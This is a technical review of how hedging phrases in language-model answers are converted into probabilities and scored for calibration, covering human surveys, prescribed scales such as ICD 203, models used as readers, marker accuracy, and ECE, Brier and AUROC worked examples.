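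In Vogel and colleagues' results, the studies differed significantly from one another on 29 of the 35 expressions, so their conclusion that there is a common consensus across studies seems too strong. They also note that people in Britain, Greece and Malaysia put 23 phrases in a fairly stable order but gave them considerably different numbers. The studies' participants were mostly students, and only one study asked patients. Some of the older studies probably also appear in Mosteller and Youtz's collection, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

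Kucharski's quiz is much larger than any of these. seanthimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, counts 98,306 ratings from 5,174 people, who each rated 19 phrases. The largest earlier survey that is openly available had just over a hundred people. Kucharski's participants chose to take the quiz, so they don't represent the public, but their backgrounds seem to have made little difference. Americans' estimates were about 1.03 times as high as those of British participants, or around 2 percentage points higher for a phrase at 70%.

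The table gives eight phrases with an average from one source and some indication of how far the figure can be trusted.

| Phrase | Average | Source of the average | Variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definite | 95% | Vogel and colleagues | Confidence interval 90–99% |
| Quite likely | 79% | Lichtenstein and Newman | 72% in Duan and colleagues' combined table |
| Likely | 72% | Lichtenstein and Newman, quoted by Duan and colleagues | Middle half of readers 55–85% (Beyth-Marom); extremes 50–95% (Reagan and colleagues, quoted by Vogel and colleagues) |
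| Reasonably possible | 62% | Vogel and colleagues | Confidence interval 58–66% |
| Perhaps | 50% | Vogel and colleagues | Confidence interval 43–57% |
| Possible | 37% | Mosteller and Youtz, quoted by Petridis and colleagues | 17–89% in the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review |
| Quite unlikely | 11% | Lichtenstein and Newman | 24.5% in Duan and colleagues' combined table |
| Impossible | 7% | Vogel and colleagues | Confidence interval 0–14%; 1% in Mosteller and Youtz |

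The confidence intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pooled average. They show how precisely the studies estimate the average, but almost nothing about how much readers differ. If 1,000 readers give answers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of only 0.6 points, but roughly a third of the readers are more than 20 points from it.

Two projects can also use different values for the same phrase while citing the same literature. "Quite unlikely" is 11% in one column of the table and 24.5% in the other. Duan and colleagues list "reasonably possible" as 50% in their combined table, but Vogel and colleagues, whom they cite as a source, report 62%. A study that borrows survey values should therefore list each value and the survey it came from.

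### What an average hides

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a cure is "possible". She may mean 5%, while the patient hears 70%. Neither is likely to notice, because people tend to underestimate how differently others read these words. Readers also disagree when they compare two phrases instead of giving numbers. When Kucharski asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveyed the higher probability, participants split almost evenly.

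Petridis and colleagues describe two groups of people who interpret "possible" differently, one putting it near zero and the other near 50%. The first group seems to hear "it can't be ruled out", and the second "it could go either way". If a quarter of readers took the word to mean 2% and the rest 49%, the average would be 37%. A model whose "possible" answers were right 37% of the time would then look perfectly calibrated, even though no reader took the word to mean 37%.

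Reviewers disagree about whether "possible" is usable. Hashim (2024), in *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, lists five terms that laypeople and health professionals interpret reliably. Petridis and colleagues name "possible" as one of the five, along with "likely", "unlikely", "very likely" and "very unlikely". The disagreement may depend on what each reviewer counts as reliable. A group's average interpretation can be about the same in study after study even though its members interpret the word differently. Those differences matter more than the average for scoring a model, so results for "possible" should be reported separately and not just included in a total.

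According to Petridis and colleagues, *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2012) showed that people translate negative phrases into numbers less precisely than positive ones, whether or not the average changes. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), a larger study of the general population, found the same pattern. The average for "unlikely" is therefore a less precise guide to how an individual reader interprets the word than the average for "likely", even if both averages come from the same people.

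The number also doesn't capture a word's direction. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, discusses how "possible" draws attention to the chance that something happens, while "doubtful" draws it to the chance that it doesn't. This can matter when survey values are turned back into words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used the averages of Vogel and colleagues to build a nine-step scale for training models to hedge. The scale labels an answer "impossible" if its confidence is 10% or less. That agrees with the word's pooled average of 7%, but if a model names a film's director and then adds "It is impossible", the second statement contradicts the first.

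Context also affects the number readers assign to a phrase. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013, first presented in 1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, point out that nuclear safety engineers mean something different by "uncommon" than physicians do. Even within one conversation, a doctor may use "unlikely" for one probability when talking about an allergy to an antibiotic and for another when talking about death during an operation. The two events differ in severity and in base rate, meaning how often they happen in general. Someone who knows that an event is rare can read "unlikely" as a smaller number than someone who thinks it is common.

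Readers also allow for differences in how other people use hedges. Henrion and Druzdzel cite a finding by Wallsten and colleagues that people assign a wider range of probabilities to a phrase when someone else uses it than when they use it themselves. Asking "What do you mean by 'likely'?" may therefore produce narrower ranges than asking "What does this speaker mean by 'likely'?" The second question is the right one for a chatbot's hedges.

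None of the studies pooled by Vogel and colleagues asked about chatbots. Half gave no context, and most of the others concerned medicine. The words usually described whether an event would happen, whereas a chatbot's "probably" usually describes whether its own answer is right. How readers interpret that "probably" may also depend on a base rate, which here is how often they think chatbots are right. Someone who expects 95% of the answers to be correct may take "probably" to mean 85%, and someone who distrusts chatbots may take it to mean 60%. This is a guess based on the work on context, and testing it would require a survey with real answers from a model.

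### Scales that fix the meaning in advance

Some organisations prescribe the meaning of probability words to their writers and hope that readers will follow. The US intelligence agencies have used the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) since 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own. Several of the phrases differ slightly between them:

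| ICD 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

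The IPCC's categories overlap, unlike the adjacent ones in ICD 203. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely" in an IPCC report, and many readers won't guess that "likely" goes up to 100%.

A model whose "likely" answers are right 60% of the time is calibrated according to ICD 203, but overconfident according to the IPCC scale and Lichtenstein and Newman's average of 72%.

Prescribed scales and ordinary readers differ most clearly on "unlikely". Under ICD 203, an analyst can use the word for a 40% chance, but the survey averages for it are about 14% to 20%. A reader who takes the word in its ordinary sense would therefore put the chance at half the analyst's estimate or less.

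Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers interpret ICD 203's phrases as it defines them. They showed people statements containing the phrases and compared several ways of presenting the official numbers. Without any numbers, 32% of interpretations matched the scale. Printing the range in the text next to the phrase raised this to 66%, which still left a third of interpretations outside the range. Petridis and colleagues note that the match was poorer for negative phrases.

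Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, started instead from people's own estimates and looked for the set of ranges that would give the most agreement between writers and readers. Their scale for climate reports communicated better than the official one. This makes sense because readers don't have to learn anything new, but the method can only help with phrases on which people roughly agree. British intelligence reports use "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40% to 50%, and that phrase had the highest variance of the 19 phrases in Kucharski's quiz.

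A developer could easily tell a chatbot to follow ICD 203, but its users wouldn't see the instruction. They would be like the readers who matched the scale 32% of the time. Scoring the model against ICD 203 fairly tests whether it uses the scale as its developer intended, but not whether it misleads people.

### Phrases that surveys rarely cover

Survey researchers have mostly studied words used in forecasts and medical advice. Chatbots also write phrases like "I think" and "I'm not sure", for which there are few reader ratings. For example, Duan and colleagues' combined table lists 2,227 ratings for "likely" but only 96 each for "I think it's" and "not sure".

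The larger count appears to be an estimate. Multiplying Vogel and colleagues' 18 results for "likely" by their average sample size of 111.75, then adding Lichtenstein and Newman's 188 people and Beyth-Marom's 27, gives 2,226.5. The real number could be much lower or higher, but "likely" would still have many times the coverage of "I think it's".

The 96 ratings come from a 2009 study by Wesson and Pulford, *Verbal Expressions of Confidence and Doubt*. Its participants used a scale from 1 to 7, and Duan and colleagues stretched the scale to run from 0 to 1:

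value = (rating − 1) / 6

An average rating of 4 therefore becomes 50%. This gives "I think it's" a value of 63%, "not sure" 42%, and "I'm not sure, but it may be" 53%. But a person who picks the middle of a seven-point scale may just mean "moderately confident", without implying that half of such answers are right. Values around 50% also fit poorly with how rarely participants relied on hedged answers in the game by Zhou and colleagues, even though reliance isn't a probability. The rescaled values look too unreliable to base a calibration score on.

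A team that finds many such phrases in its collection will probably need its own survey, though it can be small. If readers' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 readers are enough to estimate the average to within about 4 points. The survey should show readers complete answers to questions they can't answer themselves. The team should report the median and the middle half of the responses as well as the average, so that a split like the one over "possible" is visible.

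### Using a language model as the reader

A language model can answer a survey in place of people, for any phrase, in minutes and at almost no cost, but its own beliefs can affect its answers. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, the models tested turned phrases into numbers broadly as people do, but they gave a phrase a higher probability when it came with a statement they held to be true than when it came with one they held to be false. People do this too, but much less.

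This is a serious problem for scoring, because the reader's knowledge can be mistaken for information in the hedge. Suppose a chatbot writes "probably" in all 100 of its answers and gets 60 right, for an AUROC of 0.5. A second model that can answer every question correctly then rates how sure each answer sounds. If it rates "probably" as 80% in correct answers and 65% in wrong ones, the AUROC rises to a perfect 1, even though all of the information came from the second model.

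Replacing the answer with a blank or an invented name before the judge sees it would remove most of this effect. Petridis and colleagues went further and removed the whole sentence. They gave 19 models, from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, each of 11 phrases on its own. After explaining the scale, they asked each model for a whole number from 0 to 100, ten times per phrase. They compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

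On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did. Their values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were very close to the human ones. "Possible" was furthest off, at about 51 against the human 37, and its value also varied most between models.

For the other phrases, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. Petridis and colleagues report the sum of the numbers for each pair of opposite phrases. The last column shows half the difference between the models' sum and people's, which is the average shift for the two phrases.

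| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average shift per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible and certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Improbable and probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely and likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

These shifts are small compared with the disagreement between people. In Beyth-Marom's survey, the middle half of the answers for "likely" spans 30 points. But the shifts still matter if a calibration error of 5 points would change a conclusion. Some of the difference may also reflect changes in usage, because the human averages all date from 1990 or earlier.

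The paper's abstract mentions the upward shift only for negative phrases such as "unlikely" and "improbable". In the results, both positive and negative phrases shift upward, and the evidence that negative ones shift further is thin. The extra shift has a mean of 2.1 points (p = 0.05) and a median of 0.9, and it was no longer significant when the models had to explain their numbers. Petridis and colleagues fairly call the difference between negative and positive phrases "suggestive rather than established".

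Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent across attempts, but it didn't remove the upward shift, and it made the models' answers differ more from each other. It also caused some strange failures. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and once 90% after reversing the scale. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a 1 because it judged how likely the prompt's text was to appear in ordinary writing. A few such answers can change an average of ten by a lot, so anyone using a model as a reader should check the individual answers.

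### Whether a model agrees with itself

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model uses the words consistently in both directions. They gave the model a number and asked for the word or short phrase that fits it best. In a separate query, they gave it that phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 70 into "likely" and then "likely" into 75, the error is 5 points. They drew 30 numbers at random and made the round trip five times for each, so the score is an average over 150 trips:

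error = (1/150) × Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

where xᵢ is the starting number and x̂ᵢ the one that comes back.

A model that uses only a few different hedges cannot score a perfect 0. If its hedges translate to only k different numbers, evenly spaced and used as well as possible, the average error is still 25/k, or 1.7 points for k = 15. A model that ignored the question and always said "even chance" would be off by 25 points on average.

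| Model | Average error in points |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The last four models did no better than one that always answers "even chance". They may not be worse either, because with only 30 starting numbers the error of a constant answer could easily be 2 or 3 points away from 25. Petridis and colleagues therefore also shuffled the returned numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled pairs matched as well as the real ones. By this test, they could not tell Mistral 7B's answers from chance. Llama 3 8B was borderline, and the other 17 models did clearly better than chance. Within model families, larger versions mostly had smaller errors.

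The small models were also less consistent in their wording. Given the same number five times, Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases on average, while GPT-5.4 almost always used the same one. These results are a good reason not to use a small model as the reader, even though it is cheap to run over a large collection.

A model can be consistent with itself and still disagree with people, since it could use "possible" for 51% in both directions every time. Its consistency also doesn't show how well its hedges match its accuracy when it answers questions. Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" will underestimate the probability the model is expressing. Their warning assumes that the model attaches the same number to the word when it writes an answer as when someone asks for a definition. Their experiment doesn't test this assumption, and the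 values that Duan and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers are a reason to doubt it.

A large model is thus a fairly good substitute for the average reader of a common phrase. It reproduces the spread among readers poorly, because several of the strongest models gave nearly the same number every time for almost every phrase, where people would have differed by tens of points. Human averages already exist for the common phrases, so a substitute would be most useful for "I think it's" and "I'm not sure, but", which were not among the 11 phrases. Until someone compares models with people on those two, a team that uses a model's readings also needs to ask at least a sample of human readers.

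## Getting numbers from the model's own record

A survey shows what probability people attach to "likely", but a model may use the word differently. Researchers can instead assign each marker the model's accuracy in the answers where it appears. If a model wrote "likely" in 200 answers and 150 of them were right, "likely" gets 75%.

### Marker accuracy

Liu and colleagues define this value for a marker W, a dataset D and a model M:

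acc(W, D, M) = (1 / |Q_W|) × Σ 1[M(q) is correct]

Q_W is the set of questions in D that the model answered using the marker, and |Q_W| is the number of questions in that set. The sum runs over those questions, and the bracketed term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value depends on the marker, the model and the questions, so a new model or subject may need a new measurement.

Liu and Cohan point out that a model may use a word like "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, which is the reason to take the numbers from the model's own record. This method also works for phrases that surveys rarely cover, such as "I think it's" or "certainty level: high". It needs answers that someone has marked right or wrong, but it doesn't need readers.

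In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues set each phrase's value to the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions. They kept survey values for phrases the model rarely chose. For GPT-4 on a set of science questions, this reduced ECE from 0.148 with survey values alone to 0.028. On trivia questions, where survey values already worked well, ECE rose slightly from 0.051 to 0.056.

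### Why only new answers can test the values

If each marker is a group and its confidence is the accuracy of the answers that use it, every gap in the ECE formula is 0. Even a model that chose its markers at random would get a perfect ECE on the answers used to calculate the values. If it used a different marker in every answer, each marker would get a value of 0 or 1, and the Brier score and AUROC would be perfect too, but none of those values would help predict whether the next answer is correct.

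Statisticians call the same calculation histogram binning when the groups are ranges of a numerical score instead of words. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the result as "empirically calibrated" and warns that this doesn't guarantee good calibration on new data. With as many groups as data points, the method memorises the outcomes.

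Researchers therefore calculate the values on one set of answers and test them on another. Here is an invented example:

| Marker | Old answers | Marker accuracy | New answers | New accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 400 | 80% | 200 | 75% | 5 points |
| Probably | 80 | 75% | 40 | 60% | 15 points |
| Perhaps | 20 | 90% | 10 | 60% | 30 points |

ECE is 0 on the old answers and (200 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.30) / 250 = 0.076 on the new ones.

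An ECE as low as 0.076 doesn't show that the markers are useful. The model got 79.6% of the old answers right and 72% of the new ones, so ignoring the markers and giving every new answer a confidence of 79.6% would also produce an ECE of 0.076. AUROC does differ, though only slightly here, with 0.54 using the markers and 0.5 without them. Any ECE based on marker accuracy should therefore appear next to an AUROC, or next to the ECE from giving every answer the same confidence.

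A model can also score well on new answers and still mislead its readers. If its "almost certain" answers are consistently right 60% of the time, the value from its own record fits perfectly. But the human table of Duan and colleagues puts the phrase at 92%, and someone who reads it that way is overconfident by 32 points.

A developer who finds such a gap can print the 60% next to the phrase or make the model use a different phrase. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) improves calibration with the second approach, treating each phrase as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number. The choice of replacement still depends on what readers take each phrase to mean, so this approach needs both the model's record and something like a survey.

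### Markers with few uses

Most models use a few phrases constantly and many others rarely. Suppose a model has written "I suspect" ten times and was right seven times. Its marker accuracy is 70%, but ten answers are too few to tell whether the long-run figure is nearer 50% or 85%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of uses, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.7 and n = 10, this is (0.892 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 0.40 to 0.89. The interval narrows slowly as the number of uses grows:

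| Right answers | Uses | Marker accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 21–100% |
| 7 | 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| 35 | 50 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 140 | 200 | 70% | 63–76% |
| 700 | 1,000 | 70% | 67–73% |

Ten uses of a marker are too few to tell whether it means "slightly worse than a coin toss" or "very probably right". Even if two markers are 70% and 80% accurate over 50 uses each, their order could easily reverse in the next batch.

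Liu and colleagues ignore markers with fewer than ten uses when they compare rankings and spread. They give the margin of error as about 23% at ten uses, 10% at 50 and 5% at 200. These figures match the usual formula for a marker that is right about 84% of the time. For a marker that is right half the time, the same formula gives 31%, 14% and 7%, so their margins are too small for many hedges.

Noise of this size raises ECE even for a perfectly consistent model. If a marker's true accuracy is always 70% and researchers estimate it from ten uses, the estimate misses by 11 points on average. With 100 uses, the average miss is about 4 points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that, for histogram binning, the number of answers needed grows roughly as B/ε², where B is the number of groups and ε is the acceptable error. Doubling the number of markers therefore takes about twice as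 many answers, and halving the error takes four times as many.

To solve the problem, the researcher needs new questions rather than repeats of the same ones. If a model answers one question 20 times with "I suspect", the 20 answers will mostly be right or wrong together, so they count for little more than one.

When those aren't available, researchers can merge phrases that mean nearly the same, although they should choose the groups before seeing which answers were right. They can also pull rare markers toward the model's overall accuracy a:

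value = (k + m × a) / (n + m)

where k is the number of right answers out of n, and m sets the strength of the pull. With a = 0.6 and m = 10, a phrase that was right once in one use gets 0.64 instead of 1, and one that was right 7 times in 10 gets 0.65. The drawback is that a rare but honest "I'm only guessing" also moves toward 60%, even if such answers are nearly always wrong.

### Whether the values hold on other questions

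Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of marker accuracy so far. They tested seven models, five with open weights and two from OpenAI, on seven datasets of yes/no and multiple-choice questions covering general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, medicine and law. They prompted each model to give its answer first and then exactly one marker. Each model then extracted the markers from its own answers, and GPT-4o mini extracted them when the model failed to. Answers without a marker were a separate category.

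The researchers calculated marker accuracy on each dataset's training questions, then used those values as confidences for test questions from the same dataset and from the other six. For comparison, they had the models state a percentage instead of a marker. The three error columns give ECE in percentage points. The last column shows how similarly the markers rank on different datasets, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

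| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets | Stated percentages | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.09 | 15.95 | 22.70 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.58 | 24.81 | 24.46 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.85 | 23.60 | 21.84 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.66 | 20.38 | 17.98 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.78 | 10.40 | 8.86 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.65 | 17.15 | 12.79 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 8.55 | 11.84 | 7.56 | 0.28 |
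| Average | 8.17 | 17.73 | 16.60 | 0.21 |

The average error more than doubles when the marker values come from a different dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that markers work well on similar questions but not on different ones. The claim about different questions is well supported. The claim about similar questions has weaker support, because their only baseline is the model's stated percentages, and that comparison favours the markers. They calculated the marker values from right and wrong answers on the same dataset but used the percentages without correction. A fairer test would also replace each stated percentage with its accuracy on the training questions. Even without that correction, GPT-4o's percentages had a lower error than its markers, which contradicts the paper's statement that the markers always did better within a dataset.

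Across datasets, markers and percentages differ by only 1.13 points on average. Markers did worse for six of the seven models, though by just 0.35 points for Mistral 7B. These results suggest that moving to new subjects removes the markers' advantage, but not that it makes them much worse than percentages.

The error across datasets is large because marker accuracy rises and falls with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. If a model used its words consistently, it would write "certain" less often and "probably" more often on hard questions, and answers with either word would be right as often as on easy ones. These models seem instead to have used the words much as before while getting more answers wrong. A marker with an average accuracy of 70% typically varied by about 16 points in either direction between datasets.

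The rank correlation of 0.21 is a more serious problem, because harder questions alone wouldn't change the order of the markers. A model could be less accurate on law than on arithmetic, while its "fairly certain" answers were still more accurate than its "possibly" answers in both subjects. Rare markers could explain some of the disorder, since a marker used only ten times has a sampling error about as large as the whole spread between markers. But when Liu and colleagues kept only markers with at least 100 uses, the average correlation was still 0.21.

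Raising the threshold reduced the standard deviation of marker accuracies within a dataset from about 20% of their mean to 12%, so some of the apparent difference between markers was probably noise. The common markers differ less in accuracy than their wording suggests.

Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker with at least ten uses and an accuracy below 10%. Liu and colleagues treat the rarity of such markers as a failure to express uncertainty, but their datasets make such low accuracy unlikely. Guessing gets half of yes/no questions right, and 20% to 25% of multiple-choice questions with four or five options. If a marker had 5% accuracy on yes/no questions, the model could get 95% of them right by reversing its answers. The arithmetic problems were also yes/no questions, since the model only had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. Open questions, where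 a guess is almost always wrong, would be a better test of whether a model has markers for when it knows almost nothing.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that values transfer poorly, even within a dataset, when the dataset mixes many subjects. The average error was 15.97 points on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 14.42 on StrategyQA, which asks yes/no questions about many topics. It was 6.25 to 9.53 on the medical, arithmetic and legal sets. The comparison leaves out two general-knowledge sets. If the averages come from the same calculation as the 8.17, those two sets must have had errors of only about 2 points each, which doesn't fit the explanation. StrategyQA also has just 229 test questions, so much of its error may be due to chance.

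A smaller experiment compared easy and hard problems within mathematics. The rank correlation was 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues call these correlations low, but they are two to three times the same models' averages across subjects. A change of difficulty alone may therefore change the ranking less than a change of subject does.

In more accurate models, marker accuracy varied less between datasets (a correlation of −0.88 with model accuracy) and the ranking was more stable (0.75). The first correlation is partly built into the measure of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean and so tends to fall as accuracy rises. The sample is also small, with seven models, three of them from one family.

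All of these models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Liu and Cohan included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and averaged internal confidence instead of accuracy. They found much steadier rankings, although much of the stability came from plain answers.

### Fitting values to answers with several markers

Marker accuracy is easy to calculate when each answer has one marker. If an answer contains both "I think" and "likely", counting it once for each marker doesn't show which one was informative. VOCAL, a method from Duan and colleagues, handles this by fitting the values of all markers at once.

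They started from their table of human values, which runs from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". The table combines three older surveys with the pooled results of Vogel and colleagues. Where a survey gave a range, they used its midpoint, so 55% to 85% for "likely" became 70%. They then averaged the sources, giving more weight to those they considered more prominent.

For VOCAL, they replaced the human values with numbers that minimise the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a set of probabilities predicts outcomes:

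L = −(1/N) × Σ [z log c̄ + (1 − z) log(1 − c̄)]

N is the number of answers, z is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c̄ is the average value of the markers in that answer. If a marker always appears alone and k of the n answers containing it are right, its best value is k/n, which is its accuracy. VOCAL assigns the marker this value, apart from the effect of smoothing.

When answers contain several markers, a marker's fitted value can be quite different from the accuracy of the answers containing it, because the value also depends on the other markers in those answers. Suppose 100 answers contain only "I think" and 70 are right, while another 100 contain both "I think" and "likely" and 50 are right. The fit gives "I think" a value of 0.7. The values of the two markers have to average 0.5, so "likely" gets 0.3, even though half of the answers containing it are right. If only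 35 of the second 100 had been right, "likely" would get 0.

Duan and colleagues also add a penalty that pulls similar phrases toward similar values, which helps with rare markers:

penalty = γ × Σ W_ij (c_i − c_j)²

W_ij is the similarity of two phrases, c_i and c_j are their values, and γ = 0.005 sets the strength of the penalty. They measure similarity by the overlap of "3-grams", which for such short phrases presumably means three-letter sequences. This compares spelling rather than meaning. All four sequences in "likely" are among the six in "unlikely", so their similarity is 4/6 = 0.67, while "likely" and "probable" share none, so their similarity is 0. The penalty therefore pulls the value of "likely" toward that of "unlikely" but not toward that of "probable". The pull is weak for common words, but rare phrases have little data to offset it. A similarity based on the human table would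 make more sense.

The experiments covered seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and six sets of questions, with 300 training questions and 1,000 test questions from each set. The prompt listed the phrases and instructed the model to use some of them in its answer. GPT-4o's AUROC on grade-school arithmetic rose from 0.41 to about 0.6, but reversing the human table would alone have raised it to 0.59.

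Results elsewhere were better, with AUROC reaching 0.700 for GPT-4o on science questions (SciQ) and 0.715 for DeepSeek-V3.1 on harder arithmetic. In five of six comparisons, VOCAL beat two methods that estimate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a single answer. Methods that sample several answers sometimes did better, particularly on trivia. VOCAL also needs a fair amount of marked data, since AUROC rose from about 0.52 with 100 training samples to 0.60 with 500.

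Duan and colleagues then tested values fitted to one model on another model's answers. On the science questions, AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72, so the models ordered their markers fairly similarly. But this doesn't show that a value of 0.8 means the same accuracy for two models. The test also used one set of questions throughout, so it didn't include the change of subject that caused most of the trouble in Liu and colleagues' study.

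The calibration results come from GPT-4o on two arithmetic sets and one medical set. Duan and colleagues first stretched the fitted values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The average ECE of these stretched scores, not of the original fitted values, was 0.131. They then tried two standard corrections, both of which require knowing which answers were right. Temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less extreme by a common factor, reduced ECE to 0.036. Isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with accuracies while keeping their order, reduced it to 0.028.

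These errors are very low, mostly because of the corrections. Semantic density, a sampling-based method, had an average ECE of 0.672 before correction and 0.036 after isotonic regression. After correction, all seven methods in the comparison had ECEs between 0.028 and 0.057. As in the invented example above, even a score with no information can reach a good ECE once someone has fitted it to outcomes.

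### Reading the published values

Duan and colleagues print the values that they fitted to GPT-4o's answers on the science questions, and it is tempting to read them as a dictionary. The last column of this table shows that every value is a multiple of 1/31:

| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o | As a fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 | 31/31 |
| Confident | 0.900 | 0.839 | 26/31 |
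| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 | 22/31 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 | 21/31 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 | 11/31 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0/31 |

The same is true of the other phrases in the full list of 23. A numerical fit that adjusts each value in small steps should not produce such a regular grid. The values may be ranks, although simple ranks don't quite fit, because two phrases share 20/31 and two others share the next step, 21/31. The researchers may instead have rescaled the values or averaged them over repeated fits. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains the scale.

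The 0.355 for "very likely" is especially doubtful because seven other phrases, including "because", "can" and "pretty clear", have exactly the same value. It may be little more than a default for phrases on which the data provided little information. The low positions of both phrases may still reflect something real about GPT-4o, but the size of the gap between 0.853 and 0.355 has no clear meaning.

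The appendix also has two lists for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are just as hard to interpret. On science questions, the values are multiples of 1/25. On medical questions, nearly all are close to 0 or 1, with "not definite" at 0.999 and "highly likely" at 0.008. "Not completely confident" is 0.760 on science and 0.003 on medicine. This could be another case of a marker's accuracy changing between subjects, but it could also be noise, since the scales are unexplained and the number of times each marker was used is unknown.

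The model reported which uncertainty phrases it had used, so these lists include words like "because", "choice" and "over time" that don't express confidence. The fit gives them values anyway. If "because" occurs mostly in answers to hard questions, it will get a low value and improve AUROC on similar questions, even though the model expressed no doubt. A researcher studying hedges has to remove such words before fitting.

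Much of this uncertainty would disappear if papers reported how many answers contained each marker and how many of those were right, with separate counts for answers that contained no other marker. Anyone could then calculate the marker accuracy and its interval, and see whether a surprising value comes from 500 answers or from five.

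## Computing the score

Once each marker has a value, from a survey or from the model's own record, the rest is arithmetic. But that arithmetic produces several scores, and they can disagree about whether the hedges are any good. This invented set of 200 answers is small enough to score by hand:

| Marker | Uses | Correct | Accuracy | Survey value | Survey value minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
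| Certain | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| Probably | 80 | 44 | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Possibly | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Not sure | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The model got 114 answers right, or 57%. Answers with stronger markers were right more often than those with weaker ones, but a reader who interprets the markers using their survey values will trust "certain" and "probably" too much and the other two slightly too little.

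### From counts to scores

With each marker as a group, the survey values give

ECE = (60 × 0.25 + 80 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.10) / 200 = 0.165

Each marker should be its own group. If a program puts "probably" and "possibly" in the same bin, their errors partly cancel and ECE drops to 0.125, even though the answers and values have not changed.

The Brier score for a marker with value p and accuracy a has two parts:

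a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = a(1 − a) + (p − a)²

The first part is the error that remains even with the best possible value, and the second is the error added by using a different one. For "certain" this gives 0.21 + 0.0625 = 0.2725, and the weighted average over all four markers is 0.267. A person who already knows that the model is right 57% of the time could ignore the markers, give every answer a 57% chance, and score 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245, which is better than using the markers' survey values.

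Replacing the survey values with marker accuracies removes the second part and lowers the Brier score to 0.236. ECE falls to 0 because the marker accuracies come from the same answers. The Brier score is more informative because 0.236 is the lowest score any values for these four words could achieve on these answers, and it is only 0.009 below the score for a constant 57%.

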